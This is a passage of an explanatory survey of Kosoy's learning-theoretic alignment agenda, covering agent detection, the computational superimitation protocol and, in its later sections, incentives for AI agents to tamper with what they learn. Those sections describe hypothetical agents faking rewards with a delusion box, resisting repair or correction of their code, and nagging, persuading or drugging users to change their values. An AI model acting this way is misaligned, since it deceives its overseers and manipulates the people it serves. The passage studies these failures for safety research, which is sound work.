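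Suppose the owner opens a letter bluntly or mildly, her assistant adds a courtesy at the end or leaves it out, and the reader is in a good or a bad mood. This gives eight possible worlds. The frame that treats the owner and assistant as one agent has four rows, one for each combination of opening and ending, and two columns for the reader's mood. The frame for the owner alone has two rows for her openings and four columns, because the assistant's choice is now part of her environment. Both frames contain the same eight worlds, and the theory allows both.

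Garrabrant and colleagues call the owner a multiplicative subagent of the pair, because the pair's options are combinations of its members' options. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, as the owner would if she promised never to write a blunt opening. They prove that every case of subagency combines these two kinds, since we can always restrict the larger agent's options and then divide what remains among its members.

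The theory also helps show when a boundary matters. Suppose we ignore the courtesies when we describe the worlds. The pair's four rows and the owner's four columns then contain duplicates, and removing them turns both frames into the same table of two openings by two moods. A robot therefore needs to decide whether the assistant is part of the agent only if the values it is considering depend on the courtesies.

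The framework, as presented in 2021, does not include probabilities and treats utility only in a rudimentary way. It shows how possible boundaries relate to each other but does not determine which one contains the person whose values the robot should learn.

### Agents as programs

The physicalist approach identifies an agent by which program it is rather than where it is. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes an agent detector built from two existing parts of the theory. For each hypothesis about the universe, the bridge transform determines which programs are running. The agency measure then scores the policy that each program computes, and the detector keeps the programs that score above some threshold. Kosoy suspects a formal connection with Cartesian frames but has not worked it out. The detector is an informal proposal, and there is no proof that it would find people.

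A physicalist robot can find itself by looking for its own source code. It does not have the owner's source code, so it needs the agency measure to pick out her program from all the others.

This would prevent some simple mistakes. If a robot receives signals from sensors on its owner's arm and learns to associate "the user" with those signals, it might end up serving the sensors. But a sensor's program only copies its input, so its score is close to zero, while the program that computes the owner's decisions has the score of 4,500 from the earlier example. A mirror does not add a second owner either, because her reflection moves according to the same program.

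Someone still has to decide what counts as the program's input and output, even though no one has to draw a surface in space. Kosoy asks whether a person's inputs and outputs are the light on her retinas and the contraction of her muscles, or electrical signals at the edge of the brain or of the cortex. Each choice defines a different program, and the universe runs all of them. It also runs one program that reads the owner's notebook and another that includes the notebook. If the best explanation of the program that reads the notebook is that she wants to keep in touch with Ruth and believes the notebook is accurate, both programs have the same goal and choosing either is harmless. If the best explanation is that she wants to follow the notebook's instructions, the detector finds two agents with different goals.

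Many programs compute the same policy. The agency measure depends only on the policy, so it gives these programs the same score and the same goals. Kosoy thinks the robot would still need to choose among them, probably by the length of their descriptions.

Treating programs that always agree as equivalent doesn't have to make the robot see agents where there are none. Suppose one program tests whether a number is prime, and another simulates a mathematician who works out the answer. If she never makes a mistake, the two programs always agree, so a calculator that runs one also runs the other in the theory's sense. But the detector can look for the mathematician's own program, which takes in what she sees and returns what she does. The calculator's display doesn't depend on whether she hums while she works, so under the conservative bridge transform, the robot would conclude that the calculator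 contains no mathematician.

A company's program contains the programs of its employees, and all of them might pass the threshold. The program with the highest score may not be the right one. Suppose a stranger in Lima has the same numbers as the owner, with a goal of 500 bits and no policy under 5,000 bits that pursues it equally well. If the two people have nothing in common and we treat them as one agent, their joint goal takes about 1,000 bits and the shortest policy that serves it equally well takes about 10,000. The pair then scores about 9,000, twice as much as either person. Adding the kettle to the owner's program, by contrast, leaves her score almost unchanged. The measure can therefore distinguish a person from a kettle, but it can't separate one person from another, so a separate step has to select the user from everything the detector finds.

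The reverse problem arises if one person consists of several agents, such as one that wants to smoke and one that wants to stop. Kosoy replies that the theory may need to allow for this, or that the agents may cooperate so closely that they behave as one. She prefers to start with the simplest model and abandon it only if it proves inadequate.

If the threshold is too low, the detector counts a fly in the room as an agent, and the robot might pursue the fly's goals as well as the owner's. Kosoy warns that a badly chosen threshold could lead to an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a teleportation machine merges a scientist with a housefly.

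A high threshold is unreliable because a short program that searches for a very long time could cut the owner's score to at most 420. A threshold of 1,000 would then exclude her, and one low enough to include her might also include the fly. Until someone defines the version of the measure that counts computing time, there is no principled way to set the threshold.

A robot can model its owner in too little or too much detail. A program that predicts only when she gets up, eats and goes to work is short, so it has a low score and reveals little about what she wants. A program that reproduces every neuron includes a lot of noise. If it differs from her brain in one slip of the tongue, it would fail an exact test of whether the universe is running it at that point. The robot therefore has to tolerate some error and decide how much a program can differ from the owner and still count as her.

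A related worry is that someone could fool the robot with a simulation of its user so crude that she would not recognise it as herself. Kosoy replies that the simulation would have to be good enough for the robot not to notice any difference, and that the detector could accept low-fidelity simulations if necessary. But a detector that accepts them might also accept a chatbot trained on the user's letters. Kosoy says she does not know how the detector would work in practice for humans, and hopes to combine the theory with brain science once it is much more mature.

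## Computational superimitation, a protocol for acting on a user's values

Computational superimitation is Kosoy's plan for an AI that finds its user among the programs the universe runs, works out what the user wants, and pursues it better than the user could. Kosoy first called it PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, where a precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a revised version called physicalist superimitation, which Kosoy later renamed computational superimitation. The protocol uses precise definitions, such as the bridge transform and the agency measure, but in 2023 Kosoy described the protocol as a whole as informal and still fairly speculative.

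### Better than imitation

Suppose the household robot's owner wants healthy plants but forgets to water them one week in three. A robot that imitated her perfectly would forget too. A robot using inverse reinforcement learning would infer that she wants to water them and would do it every week. Kosoy says that research in that field usually aims at behaviour as good as the person's, or better only because it is less noisy. A superimitator receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals much better, so it might notice that the plants need more light and move them to the window.

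This is difficult because the agency measure can probably identify a goal exactly only when an agent's score is infinite, and such an agent is already optimal. For any other agent, the inferred goal may be slightly wrong, and the robot could lose more from this error than it gains from its skill. The robot therefore needs some advantage over its owner, and Kosoy considers three.

The robot can have a larger set of actions and observations than its owner. Each one corresponds to one of hers, so the robot translates its history into her terms and applies her utility function to the result. But if she enjoys evenings by the fire, the robot can score well by sitting by the fire itself.

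Alternatively, the two could act side by side, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human and a robot both work for a reward that only the human knows. Here the robot would know the owner's whole policy in advance and see everything she sees and does. It would then optimize for her experiences instead of its own, but a headset showing her a pleasant fire would satisfy that goal as well as a real fire. How to build a robot that can observe her so completely is also unclear. A utility function over computations might solve the headset problem, but Kosoy finds both mechanisms disappointing, because the AI's superiority would come from better sensors and limbs and it might be uncompetitive.

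She prefers an advantage in computation. In her theory of metacognitive agents, an agent can run programs and see their outputs, as well as act on the outside world. Suppose the owner has to visit twelve shops and wants the shortest route. The owner compares three or four of the 479,001,600 possible orders, while the robot can check them all. Both have the same goal, but the robot knows more about the consequences of each plan.

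Kosoy suggests studying superimitation first in a Cartesian setting, where someone gives the robot the owner's policy. In a real house, the robot has to find the policy itself, and the rest of the protocol is for finding it.

### One user in one room

Suppose the robot is first switched on in a closed study with its owner. She can read everything on its screen, and it can see her through its camera and read what she types.

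In this simplified example, the robot begins with three hypotheses about the universe. Hypotheses A and B, with weights 0.6 and 0.3, describe the study the same way but differ about the program that computes the owner's decisions. Hypothesis C, with weight 0.1, adds her brother, who sits at a second keyboard and reads the same screen.

For each hypothesis, the bridge transform determines which computations are manifest. These include the programs of the owner, the kettle, the neighbour and a stranger in Lima. Because the robot is looking for programs, it isn't limited to what it has seen people do. For example, the owner's program has an output for a flood, even though she has never been through one.

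The agency measure rules out the kettle, but the robot still has to decide which of the people is its user. Kosoy proposes looking for a short, tight causal loop. In the first moments after the robot starts, what it displays affects what the user sees, and what the user does affects what the robot sees. No other agent should have such a close connection with it.

In early notes, Kosoy suggests measuring this connection by mutual information, which is how many bits one variable reveals about another. Suppose the robot displays one of sixteen symbols at random. The owner reads it, so within a second her observations contain four bits about the robot's action. The neighbour hears a beep that accompanies half of the symbols, which gives him one bit. The stranger in Lima gets none. The robot also has to check how much information it receives about the owner's actions, but it can't expect as much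 in that direction because its camera doesn't record every nerve signal that leaves her brain.

Everyone whose connection is tight enough counts as a user, and the robot discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one. It keeps A and B, which each contain one user, and discards C, which contains two. If the brother really is in the study, the robot has discarded the true hypothesis, so the people who switch it on must make sure that the room contains only one candidate.

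Kosoy has also sketched a definition of causality that uses only the bridge transform. The robot applies the transform once and records which computations in a chosen set, such as the owner's, are manifest. It then treats that record as the physical world and applies the transform again. The result shows which programs affect whether the owner's computations run. This covers the owner's observations too, because running her program on a particular input is a computation. There are two natural ways to make the record, and Kosoy was not sure which is correct.

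PreDCA also tested whether an agent was a precursor, meaning that it could have prevented the robot's code from running. The owner is a precursor because the code would not have run if she had left the switch alone. Her cat may also be one, since it could have bitten through the cable. The test fails if a hypothesis makes it certain that the owner presses the switch, because supposing that she doesn't leaves an empty hypothesis, which has no consequences to examine. Kosoy suggests using less specific versions of the hypothesis that leave the owner's choice open. PreDCA also relied on a rough scientific model of human cognition to separate people from other precursors, but Kosoy later decided that the protocol did not need one.

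Next, the robot infers a utility function for the user under each remaining hypothesis, using only what happened before it could influence her. Under A she likes fresh air, so an open window is worth 1 and a shut one 0.4. Under B she likes quiet, so an open window is worth 0 and a shut one 0.8.

To combine them, the robot chooses

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_i\zeta_i\,\mathbb{E}_{i,\pi}[U_i],$$

where the sum covers the hypotheses with exactly one user, $\zeta_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $i$, and $U_i$ is the utility function of its user. For an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, the expectation is the worst case over its members. Opening the window scores $0.6\cdot1+0.3\cdot0=0.6$ and shutting it scores $0.6\cdot0.4+0.3\cdot0.8=0.48$. If asking her first costs 0.1 in either case and she answers truthfully, asking scores $0.6\cdot0.9+0.3\cdot0.7=0.75$, so the robot asks. Her answer doesn't change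 either utility function. It is evidence about which hypothesis is true, and so about which program she was running all along.

The sum requires utilities on a common scale, which her behaviour does not determine. Doubling every value under B would leave her choices under B unchanged, but shutting the window would then score 0.72 and beat opening it. The notes on PreDCA do not specify how to normalise the utilities. They also mention a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted by its prior probability, which would not need a common scale.

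### Bargaining between possible users

Kosoy doubts that the weighted sum is the best way to combine hypotheses, partly because it does not allow acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot communicate but can each take account of what the other would do.

Suppose the robot has money to spend on wildlife and two equally likely hypotheses about its owner. Under one she mainly loves hedgehogs, and under the other owls. Each possible owner values spending on her favourite animal at 10, spending on the other's favourite at 0, and spending on woodland, which helps both animals, at 7. Each also cares about what happens in the other's universe. The basic rule spends the money on hedgehogs in the first universe and on owls in the second, because it counts only the local owner's values. Each possible owner, by her own beliefs, then expects $\frac12\cdot10+\frac12\cdot0=5$. If the robot bought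 woodland in both universes, each would expect 7.

The fuller protocol therefore infers each possible user's prior as well as her utility function, then applies Nash bargaining. This chooses the policy with the largest product of the users' gains over a fallback, which here is the policy from the basic rule. Woodland in both universes gives each user a gain of 2, so the product is $2\cdot2=4$. Woodland in only one universe leaves that universe's owner with 3.5, less than her fallback of 5, so she would refuse. For a given fallback, rescaling one user's utility does not affect which policy has the largest product. But rescaling can change the fallback, so the chosen policy can still depend on the scale of each user's utility.

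Kosoy also leaves open how to extend the protocol to serve several actual people. She speculates that the AI might handle this by arranging cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation.

### What would count as success

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls an AI approximately aligned if its policy $\pi$ approximately maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_H,\pi}[U_H]$, the expected value of the user's utility function $U_H$ according to the user's own prior $\zeta_H$. Kosoy's reason is that a user choosing which AI to run can judge the options only by what she currently wants and believes.

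An AI that starts with its owner's beliefs can still improve on them, so preferring it to one with better beliefs is less odd than it may seem. Suppose the owner has a jar of berries that she thinks are safe with probability 0.9. Eating safe berries is worth 1, eating poisonous ones is worth −20, and throwing the jar away is worth 0. Serving the berries untested has an expected value of $0.9-2=-1.1$, so on her own she would throw them away. A robot that starts with her beliefs, tests the berries and serves them only if they are safe has an expected value of 0.9. By her own beliefs she should choose that robot, even though it will soon know more than she does.

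Kosoy divides the criterion into axiological and epistemic alignment. Axiological alignment means that the AI has the right utility function, which in the protocol depends on the agency measure and on whatever theorems eventually support it. Epistemic alignment means that the AI starts from suitable beliefs. Without it, a robot that wants exactly what its owner wants will still serve her the untested berries if it starts out certain that every jar with a red lid is safe.

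The case for epistemic alignment depends on an unproved conjecture that physicalist agents in the same universe with similar priors and evidence reach similar beliefs. The AI's prior would probably differ from the owner's, much as two Solomonoff priors differ when they use different universal machines. Evidence should eventually correct for the difference if every mistake is reversible, but if there are traps (irreversible mistakes), the difference may matter before the evidence arrives. Kosoy hopes the difference would not be critical, and suggests that the protocol could make more use of the owner's inferred prior if it were.

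The criterion does not require the AI to let people correct it. Once the robot is confident about its owner's values, it defers to her only as far as those values require, so an error in the inferred utility function may be permanent. Kosoy considers corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, too unnatural to formalise easily. She thinks some weak versions may be feasible, such as a "Hippocratic principle" meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes caused by ignorance.

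### Is the user a Cartesian or a physicalist?

The agency measure explains the owner's behaviour in terms of a goal and a prior, so the protocol must specify whether these are about her own actions and observations or about the computations the universe runs. Kosoy sees three possible designs.

In the simplest case, both the owner and the AI are physicalists, and the AI can adopt the owner's loss function directly. In 2023, this required explaining how the monotonicity principle could fit the values people would hold after long reflection, and every explanation Kosoy could imagine meant accepting something strange. The conservative bridge transform seems to remove this requirement, though it does not show that people are physicalists.

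Another design treats the owner as a Cartesian agent and the AI as a physicalist one, and translates her utility function into a form the AI can use. Under the original translation, the AI would ignore any wish she had for certain computations not to run. Kosoy thought this might matter little, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run them. But the translation counts only the best-off copy of her, so the AI could satisfy the translated function by running a single happy simulation of her.

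In the remaining design, the owner is a Cartesian agent and the AI reasons from her privileged viewpoint instead of its own. Kosoy called this design a transcartesian agent and had only an early sketch of how to define one.

### Do people have utility functions?

All of these designs assume that the owner has a utility function for the robot to find. Behavioural economists have documented many choices that seem to conflict with this assumption. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a 2026 post on why alignment is technically difficult, argues more broadly that people do not perfectly match any mathematical object of reasonable size.

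Kosoy suspects that much of the behavioural research would not replicate. She attributes the remaining irrationality to limited information or computation, to errors that a suitable idealisation would remove, and to noise. She also defends expected utility as a starting point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles satisfy a few conditions acts as if it maximises expected utility. Kosoy regards such theorems as evidence rather than proof, and gives more weight to the control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning that researchers have built on the same assumption. She thinks a useful objection would include a better alternative or a concrete problem that utility functions cannot solve.

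This is a good defence of a research strategy, but the protocol needs more than a useful approximation. Kosoy's comparison with the sun's centre of mass works because astronomers use that concept where its vagueness makes no difference. But a powerful optimiser looks for unusual outcomes, and two utility functions that both fit the owner's ordinary life may differ most on those outcomes.

The owner's preferences may also change with time in a predictable way. Suppose she divides the value of a sum of money by one plus the number of days until she receives it. She prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, since $110/32\approx3.4$ and $100/31\approx3.2$. Thirty days later she prefers \$100 at once to \$110 the next day, since the values are now 100 and 55. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. Kosoy gives the same reply as for a person made up of several agents. But if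 the owner takes the \$100, her present and future selves are not cooperating fully, and the robot has to decide whether to lock the money away for a day.

A critic of PreDCA raised a related concern about moral change. An AI that acts on the values of present people could permanently lock in the quirks of one civilisation, because there may be no theory that can separate those quirks from what people would endorse later. Kosoy does not regard lock-in as a meaningful concern. The critic accepts that users may want future generations to decide for themselves, in which case their utility functions will include that wish. But the robot would have to infer the wish from the owner's past, and a wish about distant generations may have had little effect on what she did.

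### A specification without an algorithm

The protocol defines what the AI should optimise but doesn't give a practical way to compute it. No program could follow it literally, because the agency measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, and the robot would have to examine every hypothesis and every program running in each one. Kosoy compares this with Bayesian learning in small environments, where efficient algorithms come close to the optimal policy without doing the full calculation. She hopes for a similar approximation here, but said in 2023 that its details were unknown and would have to wait for much more progress on the foundations.

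She plans to begin with a toy model with openly unrealistic assumptions and prove that it is aligned. Later models would tighten the limits on computation, from anything computable to polynomial space and then polynomial time. A semi-realistic model is one that people could conceivably build in a utopian scenario, for example with a hundred years and no competing research.

Most of the formal progress since 2023 has been in the theory underlying the protocol. Ogren's 2025 proofs about the conservative bridge transform are relevant to the step that finds manifest computations. They are a substantial advance because they address the monotonicity problem, which Kosoy considers by far the biggest issue the protocol had. The regret bounds and the fast bandit algorithm of 2024 to 2026 are relevant to learning, but they don't yet apply to physicalist agents.

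In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy also lists a way to account for running time in string machines (a language for describing programs) and "infra-Bayesian haggling", which she considers the most promising approach to interactions between several agents. Metacognitive agents, the source of the robot's advantage in computation, seemed increasingly important to her but had not yet been analyzed in depth. She lists no new theorem about detecting agents, identifying the user or inferring the user's utility function.

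### The exchange of 2026

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that the relationship people want between a machine and its user is too complex to write down in advance. It illustrates the difficulty with the challenge "write me a formula for your favorite human please". Defining the user as "the agent with access to this terminal" fails if the machine seizes the terminal and becomes its own user. According to the post, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works only if people are perfectly rational or someone can specify exactly how they are not. The post says that computational superimitation makes quite different assumptions, which very few people understand well enough to question.

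The causal loop in the study is a more careful version of the terminal shortcut. The robot should gain nothing by seizing the terminal later, because the protocol uses only the robot's first moments and the user's past before then. The post's other question, what "agent" means, is harder for Kosoy to answer while the agency measure is still a toy model.

The post mainly argues that a machine may need to be competent before it can learn to care about a particular person, and that by then it can interfere with attempts to correct it. Superimitation avoids this by writing care for that person into the objective before any learning starts. But the definition then has to be right from the outset, and the post expresses doubt that anyone could be certain of having found the right one.

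In the discussion under *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, one reader suggested that language models make formulas unnecessary, because ordinary language can identify a person far more compactly. Someone replied that reinforcement learning may shift a model's language from its usual meaning towards whatever earns reward.

The post also compares alignment to mind uploading. A machine could scan a person's brain, run the scan, and let the upload pause the world whenever it wanted time to think. Like a superimitator, the upload would have the advantage of extra computation, but it would keep the person's biases along with her goals, so this approach would not need a theory of agency to separate the two. According to the post, the necessary scanning technology is decades behind AI.

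Its author hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had specified alignment correctly and then try to build a superintelligent AI. Kosoy, replying for herself and her research organisation, CORAL, said she hopes people will build one based on superimitation or a later version of it, under four conditions. First, the theory must be much more developed. Second, researchers must have reduced its assumptions to a simple core, studied their implications in detail, and connected them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Third, they must have tested the assumptions on scaled-down systems, using interpretability tools derived from the theory. Fourth, waiting for stronger validation must be infeasible because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

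Kosoy welcomed criticism from other researchers and said that she and CORAL would support a global moratorium that applied to them too. Without one, they do not promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come. The fourth condition concerns the behaviour of rival projects, so it provides no evidence that the protocol is safe. If it were met, the protocol's own designers might have to judge under severe time pressure whether they had met the other three.

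## Incentives to change the values being learned

The household robot learns its owner's values in the same house where it acts on them, so its actions can affect what it learns. It could tape a picture of a tidy room over its camera, which would corrupt its observations. It could nag its owner until she gives a convenient answer, which would corrupt the process that learns her values. Or it could change her values, with a drug or prolonged persuasion, until she actually wants whatever is easiest to provide. Removing one of these incentives can leave the other two in place.

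### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model corrupted observations with a "delusion box", a device between an agent and the world. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program $d$. The world sends an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first $d$ changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any program. Ring and Orseau ask which of four variants of AIXI would use the box.

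A reinforcement learner would program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds if $\bar r$ is 0.5. Exploration can raise $p$ above this threshold.

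An agent that judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal also uses the box. The utility of reaching the goal halves with every step the agent takes. If the box can display the required observations in three steps and the real work takes ten, the agent prefers the box when its chance of working is above $2^{3-10}=1/128$. An agent that earns utility for correct predictions uses the box to make its observations predictable, and no longer observes the world.

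The exception is an agent that tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. The box returns only what the agent has programmed, so the agent learns nothing from it. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent of this type may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, a household robot of this type would only want to learn about the house and would have no reason to clean it.

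They present these results as arguments, not theorems. They also consider agents whose code the environment can overwrite. In a simplified case with two possible programs, the optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. So a robot that has faked its reward would still have a reason to stop its owner from repairing it.

### What a utility function over the world removes

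Dewey's observation-utility maximiser can resist the box because its utility function depends on its actions as well as its observations, so it can assign a low value to any history in which the robot tapes over its camera. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, because the function can reward only that policy. They acknowledge that programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

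Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, responds to the delusion box with an agent that first learns a model of its environment, then computes utility from the states of that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are rather than what he sees, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his picture of them less accurate.

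For example, suppose the robot can send a cleaning machine to one of the two upstairs bedrooms with dust lights. If it reads the lights, it sends the machine to a room with a red light when there is one, and expects 1.65 clean rooms afterwards. If it has painted both bulbs green, it has to guess and expects only 1.5, so corrupting its own observations lowers the expected number of clean rooms by 0.15.

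Hibbard supports the approach with two examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The designer also has to describe the things that matter before knowing what model the agent will learn, and the description may match nothing in that model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that the agent needs an accurate model, but that an agent without one has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself while drying his hair.

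A utility function over the world therefore removes the incentive to corrupt observations, provided that the robot's model distinguishes a painted bulb from a clean room. The incentive to corrupt the learning process remains if the robot has to learn which function over bedrooms is right, because it learns this from evidence it can influence. The incentive to change the person also remains. Her wishes are part of the world, so if the function rewards the robot for satisfying whatever she wants at the time, the robot can gain by making her wishes easier to satisfy.

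### Rigging the learning process

Suppose the owner wants either the attic sorted or the lawn mown, and the robot considers these equally likely. The robot is bad at sorting, so it achieves 4 by sorting the attic if she wants that, and 10 by mowing the lawn if she wants that. It achieves 0 by doing the wrong job. If it asks her and she answers honestly, it achieves $\frac12\cdot4+\frac12\cdot10=7$ on average.

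It could instead nag her until she says "the lawn". If her answer determines the goal, the robot scores 10. But if she wanted one or the other before the robot spoke, mowing the lawn is worth $\frac12\cdot0+\frac12\cdot10=5$. Nagging therefore scores higher than asking under the learned goal, but lower under the true one.

Dewey's formula $\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$ allows either result, depending on how the designers define $P(u\mid h)$. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, state what a safe definition requires. They describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ that it gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. Let $\xi$ be the agent's prior over environments $\mu$. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment such that

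$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

The environment already determines what the agent should value, and the history only helps the agent find out which environment it is in.

Their weaker condition concerns averages. Let $e_\rho(h)$ be the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the expected result

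$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. If the owner's answer determines the goal, asking leads on average to an equal mixture of the attic and lawn functions, while nagging leads to the lawn function alone. That process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect evidence about a fixed fact to shift its beliefs in a particular direction on average. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the owner answers by pressing one of two buttons, and the robot can swap their wires before it has any hint of which she will press. If it does, it still learns each goal with probability one half, so the process is unriggable, but it always learns the wrong one. It still expects 7 by the learned goal, even though everything it does is worthless to her, so it would swap the wires for the slightest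 convenience.

In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip decides its colour. Beforehand, the agent can reverse which side's victory earns it the reward. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

They prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history, possibly on a larger set of environments with the same predictions. Both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour. In the swapped-wires example, their construction adds worlds in which the robot receives the signal "attic" whether or not it swaps the wires. The true reward function in those worlds is $\frac32$ of the attic function minus $\frac12$ of the lawn function, and no owner in the example has that reward function. An unriggable agent therefore behaves as if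 it were discovering a fact, but that fact need not be about the person it serves.

An agent sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the agent might learn. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some mixture-preserving relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal agent do this. An unriggable process therefore never leads the optimal agent to make such a sacrifice.

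One demonstration of the effect uses a grid of twelve squares, where an agent asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracts 0.1 from the total. In one version, the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent knows this, but still walks to the mother and back before collecting the money, and scores 9.5. It would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money, and the detour is worse for a doctor too.

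In another version, both parents would say "doctor", but the agent avoids asking either. It remains undecided, collects the money and counts its reward as 4.9, though its reward would be −0.1 if judged by the parents' answer. The grid illustrates the definitions but doesn't show how often large learning systems would behave this way.

### Changing what the agent optimises

Armstrong and colleagues can use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If someone tells a robot to maximise the reward function that will be in an envelope in an hour, the robot can write that function itself. If the instruction instead refers to the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the robot on, the robot gains nothing by writing a new one.

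Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to compare this remedy with others. The nodes in these diagrams represent the agent's decisions, events in the world and the agent's utility, which is the quantity it maximises. The arrows represent causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its utility. Even then it may have no incentive, because the effect along the path may be zero.

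The test case is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. Meeting the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1.

| What the agent optimises | What it does in the grid | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|
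| The reward it receives | Makes rocks and diamonds both count as good, then collects both | To rewrite the reward function |
| Its current reward function, knowing that a changed function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks | To protect the current function, even a wrong one |
| Its current reward function, planning as if the function would never change | Meets the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds | None to influence the function |
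| The function the user intends, with her input as evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds | To make her input more informative |
| The function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | To learn what would have happened |

One assumption behind these results is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

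A robot that treats the user's input as evidence can also make mistakes when it has no incentive to manipulate her. Nobody observes the function she intends, so the designers must assume how it relates to her behaviour. Suppose they tell the robot that nagging produces the same honest answers as asking but saves 0.5 in effort. The robot doesn't believe nagging will push her towards the lawn, but it nags her because it expects to achieve 7.5. If she always gives in and says "the lawn", it actually achieves 5.5.

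The incentive to gather information can also be harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. In the example with honest answers, knowing the owner's wish raises the robot's expected result from 5 to 7, so the robot would accept a loss of up to 2 to find out.

The counterfactual remedy has a different drawback. The agent may ignore a correction it actually receives. Suppose the safe policy is to stand still in the hall. The owner sees the robot mow over a hedgehog's nest and tells it to leave the long grass alone. She would not have said this if the robot had stayed in the hall, so it carries on mowing. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent also plan as if its learning process would never change. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process if it starts to cause trouble.

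None of this deals with changes to the person. When the agent treats her input as evidence, the diagram has no arrow from its actions to the function she intends, which assumes that the agent cannot change her values. If the function stands for whatever she wants at the time, the diagram needs that arrow, because the agent could change what she wants with the drug in Demski and Garrabrant's example. The designers therefore have to specify when her values count.

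### Counting only the user's past

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes counting only the wishes the user had before the AI began to influence her. The AI finds that point on her timeline using the theory's notion of causality between computations. It gains nothing by drugging her afterwards, because the wishes she has while drugged aren't part of its objective.

PreDCA, the earlier version of the protocol, had a similar effect because it looked for agents without first assuming a policy for the AI. A robot using PreDCA would not find the program of an altered owner if that program runs only when the robot acts in a certain way.

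The rule is meant to make the learning process uninfluenceable, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. Each hypothesis about the universe fixes one utility function for the user, whatever the robot does, and evidence only shifts the weights between hypotheses. Nagging is then worth 5 and asking is worth 7. This follows from the definitions if the robot can date its influence correctly, but nobody has proved it for the whole protocol. Armstrong and colleagues' theorems assume finite histories and ordinary probabilities, while Kosoy's hypotheses are sets of probability distributions.

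The rule allows some flexibility because the owner's program already determines how she would respond to future events. For example, the robot can know in advance that she would care for a grandson if she had one.

A real reversal in her values is harder to handle. Suppose she wants no animals in the house when the robot is delivered. Years later, a friendship with a neighbour makes her want a dog, without any influence from the robot. The rule ignores this wish just as it would ignore one caused by a drug, unless her earlier values included respect for her later ones. The counterfactual remedy could count the wish if she would have wanted a dog even if she had never had the robot. But the robot would then have to predict how years of her life would have gone without it.

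Access to her whole policy also creates a problem. Persuasion is an input to her program, so the policy includes what she would do after the robot talked her out of caring about the attic. Suppose she would then pursue a mown lawn as skilfully as she had pursued a tidy attic. One utility function that fits this behaviour rewards a tidy attic in histories where the robot doesn't persuade her and a mown lawn in histories where it does. A robot that adopted this function would expect a utility of 10 from persuading her and 4 from leaving her alone, even though it had inferred the function entirely from her past.

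Her earlier behaviour may be evidence against that function. If she always left the room when someone tried to change her mind, she evidently doesn't regard being persuaded and getting a lawn as an improvement. But if it never occurred to her that anyone would try, her behaviour may not distinguish between the two interpretations. The choice between them would then depend on the agency measure, and no theorem shows that the measure would lead to a good choice.

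### When the influence begins

The rule gets even more complicated if the owner anticipates what the robot will do. For example, before the robot is delivered, she might read a forecast of what such robots do well and plant a lawn because of it. An accurate forecast depends on the robot's policy, so the policy affects her before anyone switches the robot on. In the physicalist theory, a sufficiently exact prediction of the robot even counts as running its code.

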